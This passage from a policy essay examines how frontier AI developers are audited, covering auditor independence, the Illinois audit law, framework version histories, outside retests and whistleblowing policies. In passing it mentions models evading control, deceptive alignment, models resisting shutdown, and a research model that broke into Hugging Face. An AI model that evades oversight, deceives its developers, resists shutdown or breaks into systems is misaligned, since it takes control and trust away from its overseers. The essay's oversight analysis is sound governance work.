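- They paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

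Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Under the new one, about 6% did. The old reports were especially misleading about particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two systems and found that the improvement held up. Whether the same auditors reported truthfully depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

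The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depended on each other. Bribes could easily undo the effect of higher pay if nobody checked the readings. If readings were checked but auditors weren't randomly assigned, lenient auditors would still be more likely to be rehired. Random assignment wouldn't be enough either if the fee didn't cover a proper audit. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

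### When the developer chooses and pays

The warning is fair, but AI developers' auditors would share the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied. Gujarat had the safeguards that lawmakers usually choose (certification, rotation and penalties), yet auditors still falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of the readings. If a developer can hire a different auditor next year, its current auditor has a reason to give it a favourable result, even if a rule bans paying for one.

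Because there are so few frontier developers, each one is a very important client to an auditor. In other fields, auditors usually have to worry about their independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for six frontier developers and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its income from each. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them also own shares in a developer.

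*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits instead of the developer. It doesn't choose between these options, but it calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026. It requires level 3 audits to be funded by someone other than the audited company, so an audit that the developer pays for can reach level 2 at most, however much access the auditor has.

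Random assignment of auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the main organisations that assess frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred specialists in total. Still, a regulator could randomly assign each developer one of three or four qualified firms, which would be enough to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

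Repeat checks would need more thought, because foresight can't be measured again with the same instrument ten days later. A second team could retrace the same ten entries from the risk register without seeing the first team's results. If the two teams put six of the ten trails in different rows of the table, the results would reflect the auditors' judgment more than the company's foresight.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposes a more modest role for outsiders. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming that a developer did its own tests properly, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise that it lacks. In the report's account, outside assessment complements internal processes but doesn't replace them, and developers choose the timing and depth they expect to be most useful.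 The report doesn't cover broader auditing or checks on legal compliance.

The Forum reasonably says that internal teams know their systems best. Repeating a company's tests is also expensive and can expose its secrets. But a developer that decides where outsiders look will mostly send them to dangers it already knows about, for example by hiring a virologist because it worries about viruses. It can't hire a specialist in a hazard it has never thought of. Testing by different methods is the most likely of the three uses to find something new, because the assessors choose what to try.

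### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million to have an audit every year from 2028. That leaves about a year and a half to train enough auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

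The law gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Their report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

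Illinois has adopted only part of what worked in Gujarat. Its law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can replace the auditor the next year, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. Public reports will help a little, since an auditor who approves a company shortly before a scandal will lose some reputation.

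The law covers risk identification only narrowly. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks that the developer follows its own procedure. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A single incident must also be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical anaesthetic shortage might harm more than 50 patients, but it probably wouldn't count, because no model committed a crime or evaded control.

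The law does not require developers to search for dangers beyond those three. Its closest requirement is that they describe how they update their frameworks and what triggers an update. If a company promised to look for unknown risks, the auditor would have to check whether it kept the promise, and the state could fine the company for breaking it. That would make such a promise more credible, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out.

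The law requires companies to let employees who work on safety incidents report dangers anonymously, to update those employees every month, and to share the reports with directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this goes further than California's protections for whistleblowers, and that New York's law has none. These reports would be a good sample for an auditor tracing warnings, because each should have a dated trail from the employee to the board.

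It isn't clear that auditors will look at reports made through the reporting channel. The Illinois Act limits the audit to its section on safety frameworks, and the reporting channel is in a different section. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), however, describes the audit as covering all the developer's obligations under the Act. An auditor might still ask for the reports when assessing internal controls.

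### California and the voluntary promises

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that uses them very little can comply by saying so.

Two other California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits. This would create demand for audits, but it would also give developers a strong reason to choose whichever organisation certified most readily. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Gujarat's experience suggests that registration is worth having but won't do much while companies can still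 look for a lenient auditor.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that has no legal force. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor and the committee could help warnings reach decision-makers, but the accord's main provisions, as the press reported them, don't include a search for new kinds of risk. A federal scheme could eventually affect Illinois too, because SB 315 lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has approved, provided that those rules require equivalent audits.

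Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. METR had valuable access to internal data for its October assessment of Anthropic, but the assessment covered only one known risk.

Unlike a yearly audit, embedded evaluators could notice a warning in time to act on it. The US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant for this reason. They can go almost anywhere on the site, and they move to another plant after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

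How useful evaluators at AI developers will be depends on what they are allowed to see. An evaluator who spent June 2026 at OpenAI running tests on the next model would not have known about the alert of 27 June, but one who could read the on-call team's messages could have asked that day why the test was still running.

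## Which criteria can be checked without the developer's word

An evaluator who works inside a developer can read its on-call team's messages, but an insurer or a journalist has to judge the company by what reaches the outside. How much they can see depends on the criterion. The table sorts twelve criteria by who could check the best available evidence: anyone, outside testers or regulators, only someone with inside access, or nobody, because the criterion rests on self-report alone.

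| Criterion | Evidence that would show it | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tracked risks | Dated versions of the safety framework | Anyone | Add a risk without testing for it, or drop one in a long update |
| Publication of test results | Dates of each model's release and of its model card | Anyone | Publish only the tests the model was sure to pass |
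| Whistleblowing policy | The published terms | Anyone | Write a good policy and sideline the people who use it |
| Accuracy of test results | Outsiders' own tests of the same model | Outside testers or regulators | Give testers a weaker version, or train the model on their questions |
| Forecast accuracy | Dated probabilities, scored by an outside judge | Outside testers or regulators | Postpone the test that would settle the forecast |
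| Speed of disclosure | Dates when a breach began, when staff found it and when the victim heard | Outside testers or regulators | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Scanning process | Records of who raised each new danger, when, and what followed | Inside access | Pad the risk register with trivial entries |
| Quality of risk models | The full step-by-step models, with dated estimates | Inside access | Write the model after the decision it is meant to support |
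| Safety staffing and computing power | Payroll and computing logs | Inside access | Relabel product work as safety work |
| Authority to halt a release | A release that someone stopped at real cost to the company | Inside access | Cancel a product that was failing anyway |
| Response to warnings | Randomly chosen alerts, each followed to a decision | Inside access | Grade alerts as minor so that the rules don't apply |
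| Willingness to give up a launch over a danger that has hurt nobody | Executives' statements about what they would do | Self-report alone | Promise freely |

The third column shows who could check each criterion if the developer or the law allowed it. At most developers, no outsider reads the records needed to check the five inside-access criteria, so outsiders currently have to take the developer's word on half of the criteria in the table.

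### Conditions for halting and the power to halt

Anyone can check whether a framework discusses the authority to halt a release, but the developer can later weaken what it pledged. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and only Cohere's had neither. Six companies had both. By July 2026, four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

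A condition for halting is also useless unless someone has the authority to apply it. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the remaining risk is judged acceptable or not by "the appropriate governance function", which the company doesn't name. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind had the power to stop a deployment against the executives' wishes. The Institute's reviewers also found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions and that xAI's doesn't define a decision-maker.

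Any reader can confirm gaps like these, but confirming that the authority exists requires an actual decision as evidence. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example, though outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff would have prevailed if the executives had disagreed.

### How manipulation entered and left the frameworks

Developers date their frameworks, and older versions are usually still available somewhere, so anyone can check when a company added or dropped a risk. Manipulation is a good example because one developer added it and another dropped it within six months.

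The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* dates OpenAI's first framework to late 2023. That framework tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI replaced it on 15 April 2025 and announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

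Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered domains such as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers wouldn't want. On 22 September 2025, 160 days after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). This covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) also reported the new category.

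Readers can compare both dates with published warnings. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* listed persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Toby Shevlane, who worked at Google DeepMind, wrote the paper with co-authors including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began tracking persuasion about seven months after the paper appeared, and Google DeepMind did so after about 28 months.

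Google DeepMind noticed the danger well before adding it to its framework. In March 2024 its researchers published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of how well its Gemini models could persuade and deceive people. Two months later the company released a framework that left the subject out. An assessor who assumed the company noticed the danger only when it added it to the framework would be wrong by at least 18 months. The framework's version history records when the company was ready to set a threshold for the danger, which is closer to acting on it than to noticing it.

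The removal also doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped caring about persuasion. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Manipulation tends to work slowly, so it could fail the last test however much damage it did, but in its announcement OpenAI didn't name any criterion that persuasion failed. There is a sensible reason for such a test, since a company can still respond to a slow harm after it has begun, but only if somebody is watching for it. OpenAI also lists research categories for risks that don't yet meet all the criteria, and thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't on that list either. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

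Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation causes harm slowly. In the 2026 version of its framework, it gives this as a reason against expensive security for models that reach the manipulation threshold. It still kept manipulation on its list of risks and labelled the threshold exploratory.

Google DeepMind has done some work on the risk it listed. It described experiments that randomly assign people either to a model, which may be instructed to steer them, or to a comparison without AI (Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers measure people's attitudes before and after, and then observe their behaviour. Of the twelve developers METR compared, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA had listed the risk by December 2025. OpenAI's omission was therefore typical, although OpenAI was unusual in having previously tracked the risk.

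Version histories are tedious to use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company issued no press release for that version, unlike the three before it. In the framework itself, Google DeepMind lists the changes made in version 3.1 but gives only the dates of earlier versions. None of the listed changes weakens a commitment, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the company had in effect abandoned pause commitments from earlier versions. To check this conclusion, a reader has to compare the texts line by line.

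OpenAI's rewrite of its framework will give outsiders another chance to do this, since anyone will be able to see whether persuasion returns in the next version. Much of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

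### Retests of released models

Once a model is public, outsiders can check its developer's conclusions about it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey did this for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers had reported little danger. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low. Meta had given two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, and found that access to Llama 3 made no significant difference to their plans.

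Brent and McKelvey concluded that all three models could accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They disagreed with the developers mainly over the assumption that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill that nobody can put into words. If written guidance can replace more of that skill than the developers assumed, they underestimated the risk.

The paper doesn't show how dangerous the models were, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory and a novice might still have failed. Meta's study at least involved real people trying to use the model. But the retest used evidence the developers didn't control to challenge a step in their risk models. Outsiders can therefore judge part of a risk model's quality without inside access, provided the developer has published enough of its reasoning for them to challenge.

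Outsiders can't check a developer's findings against their own if the developer publishes none. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run trials to measure how much its current flagship model increases a person's ability to cause harm. An outsider who ran such a trial would have no company result to compare it with.

Outside testing may also come late, or the testers may depend on the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company for some time. No other company disclosed how the timing of outside testing compared with that of internal use. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Truly independent testers usually have to wait for the public release, so they never see research models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

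Retests by outside researchers come closer to measuring foresight than most other outside evidence does. If the researchers find a dangerous ability within weeks of a release and the model card doesn't mention it, the developer either missed it or left it out.

### Departing staff and a pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Despite the specific figure, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because only the company could see how it used its computers.

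In May 2024 the two leaders of the team working on the problem, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the pledged 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team. The public learned this about ten months after the pledge, mostly because people had left.

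Even an auditor with the computing logs might have found the pledge hard to enforce. Suppose a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise and has 1,000 three years later. A team with 20 units would have a fifth of the original capacity but 2% of the current one. The company could say it had kept its word, while most people who remembered the headline would expect the team to have 200 units.

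*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of about 20%, this time for the extra computing power its new monitoring uses. The figure may well be right, but like the pledge, it is self-reported until someone outside OpenAI reads the logs.

Outsiders can see that staff have left even if they don't know why. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 whose members included five senior staff. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that only two of the five still had the same or similar roles about a year later. People change jobs often in this industry, though. If each of the five had a 25% chance of moving within a year for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least three would move is about 10%. That is unusual enough to justify asking why they moved,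 but it doesn't show that anything was wrong.

Former staff's statements are usually more informative than the number who leave. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). Fortune reported that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but also said he was glad to see the framework updated. Anyone could have found the omission in the text, but it is easier to notice for someone who knows what the earlier version required.

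Former employees' accounts are independent of the developer but still need checking, preferably against what other former employees say. People who leave may have grievances, or may have seen only their own part of the company.

### Whistleblowing policies in 2026

Staff who stay can report a danger before it causes harm, if the company lets them. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. It scored all nine from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of which it took from international standards:

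| Company | Score out of 10 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 5.6 | Answers to the institute's questionnaire |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and answers to the questionnaire |
| xAI | 1.0 | Answers to the previous questionnaire |
| Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 0.5 each | Brief public statements |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 | None |

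Google's score is almost as high as Anthropic's, but it depends on what Google told the institute. Anyone can check Anthropic's score by reading the policy.

The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the averages. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored zero for both. But OpenAI scored only 2 for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators or regulators, or held back safety results, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10. This protection is more important for assessing foresight, because the people who know that a published risk assessment is wrong are mostly employees. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation.

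A policy can also be much better than the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the track records of Alibaba, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI didn't match their policies. Meta, for instance, was enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI already had a published policy when it fired the three safety researchers, and reading it doesn't settle their dispute with the company.

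DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no reported cases of retaliation, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. It could mean that staff have nothing to report, or that nobody dares to. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to have an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The result would be stronger evidence if an outsider ran the survey.

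### The easiest checks are often the least relevant

The three criteria that anyone can check all concern documents that companies write for outsiders. That makes these criteria easy to check, but it also means a company can improve the documents without changing anything else. The criteria that require inside access mostly concern what people do after they notice something, which is much closer to the ability to anticipate risks.

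The available evidence affects what assessors choose to measure. The Future of Life Institute says it designed its indicators around the evidence it could get. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their model weights, so the institute doesn't rate it. The institute warns that its approach may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

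Two hypothetical developers show how badly this can mislead an assessor. One publishes a four-page framework, posts its model cards weeks late and has no public whistleblowing policy. But inside the company, staff raised 300 possible dangers last year and risk modellers worked through the 40 most serious. The head of safety has delayed two releases, and the company lost a large customer because of one of the delays. Its forecasts to the regulator have been good, and it reports incidents within days.

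The other developer publishes a 50-page framework, a model card on every release day and an excellent whistleblowing policy. Outsiders who repeat its published tests get the same results. But its forecasts have been poor, and it took three months to report its last incident. Nobody has added to its risk register since the spring, and alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. No one has ever stopped a release, and two of its three risk modellers have moved to the product team.

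Both chief executives promise to give up a launch if they have to, so that criterion doesn't separate the companies. On the other eleven, an assessor who simply counts the criteria each company meets would get these results:

| Evidence the assessor has | Prepares well, publishes little | Prepares badly, publishes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Public documents, outside tests and regulators' records | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
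| All of these and inside access | 8 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

When all the criteria are added together, the better-prepared company scores higher only if someone has inside access, because good documents can outweigh the outside tests and regulators' records. An assessor who ignored the documents and used only those tests and records would also have chosen correctly, by 3 to 1. These checks partly avoid the trade-off because the developer doesn't control the results, and because accurate forecasts and prompt reports depend on noticing things.

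Real developers are unlikely to be this extreme. Careful companies probably publish more than careless ones on average, so public documents are still worth something. Suppose that 60% of well-prepared developers publish a lot and 30% of badly prepared ones do. For an assessor who starts with even odds, seeing that a company publishes a lot raises the chance that it is well prepared to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 67%

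If customers and regulators then rely on publication, badly prepared companies will start publishing too. Once 55% of them do, the probability that a company that publishes is well prepared is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.55), or 52%, barely better than chance.

An assessor who finds that a company publishes little should ask to see more before marking it down, because a well-prepared developer could give an auditor access to its risk register within weeks, while an unprepared one would have nothing recent to show.

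Secrecy is a disadvantage even for the developer that prepares well. If all 40 of its risk models share a mistaken assumption, such as the one about hands-on skill that Brent and McKelvey criticised, nobody outside the company can point it out.
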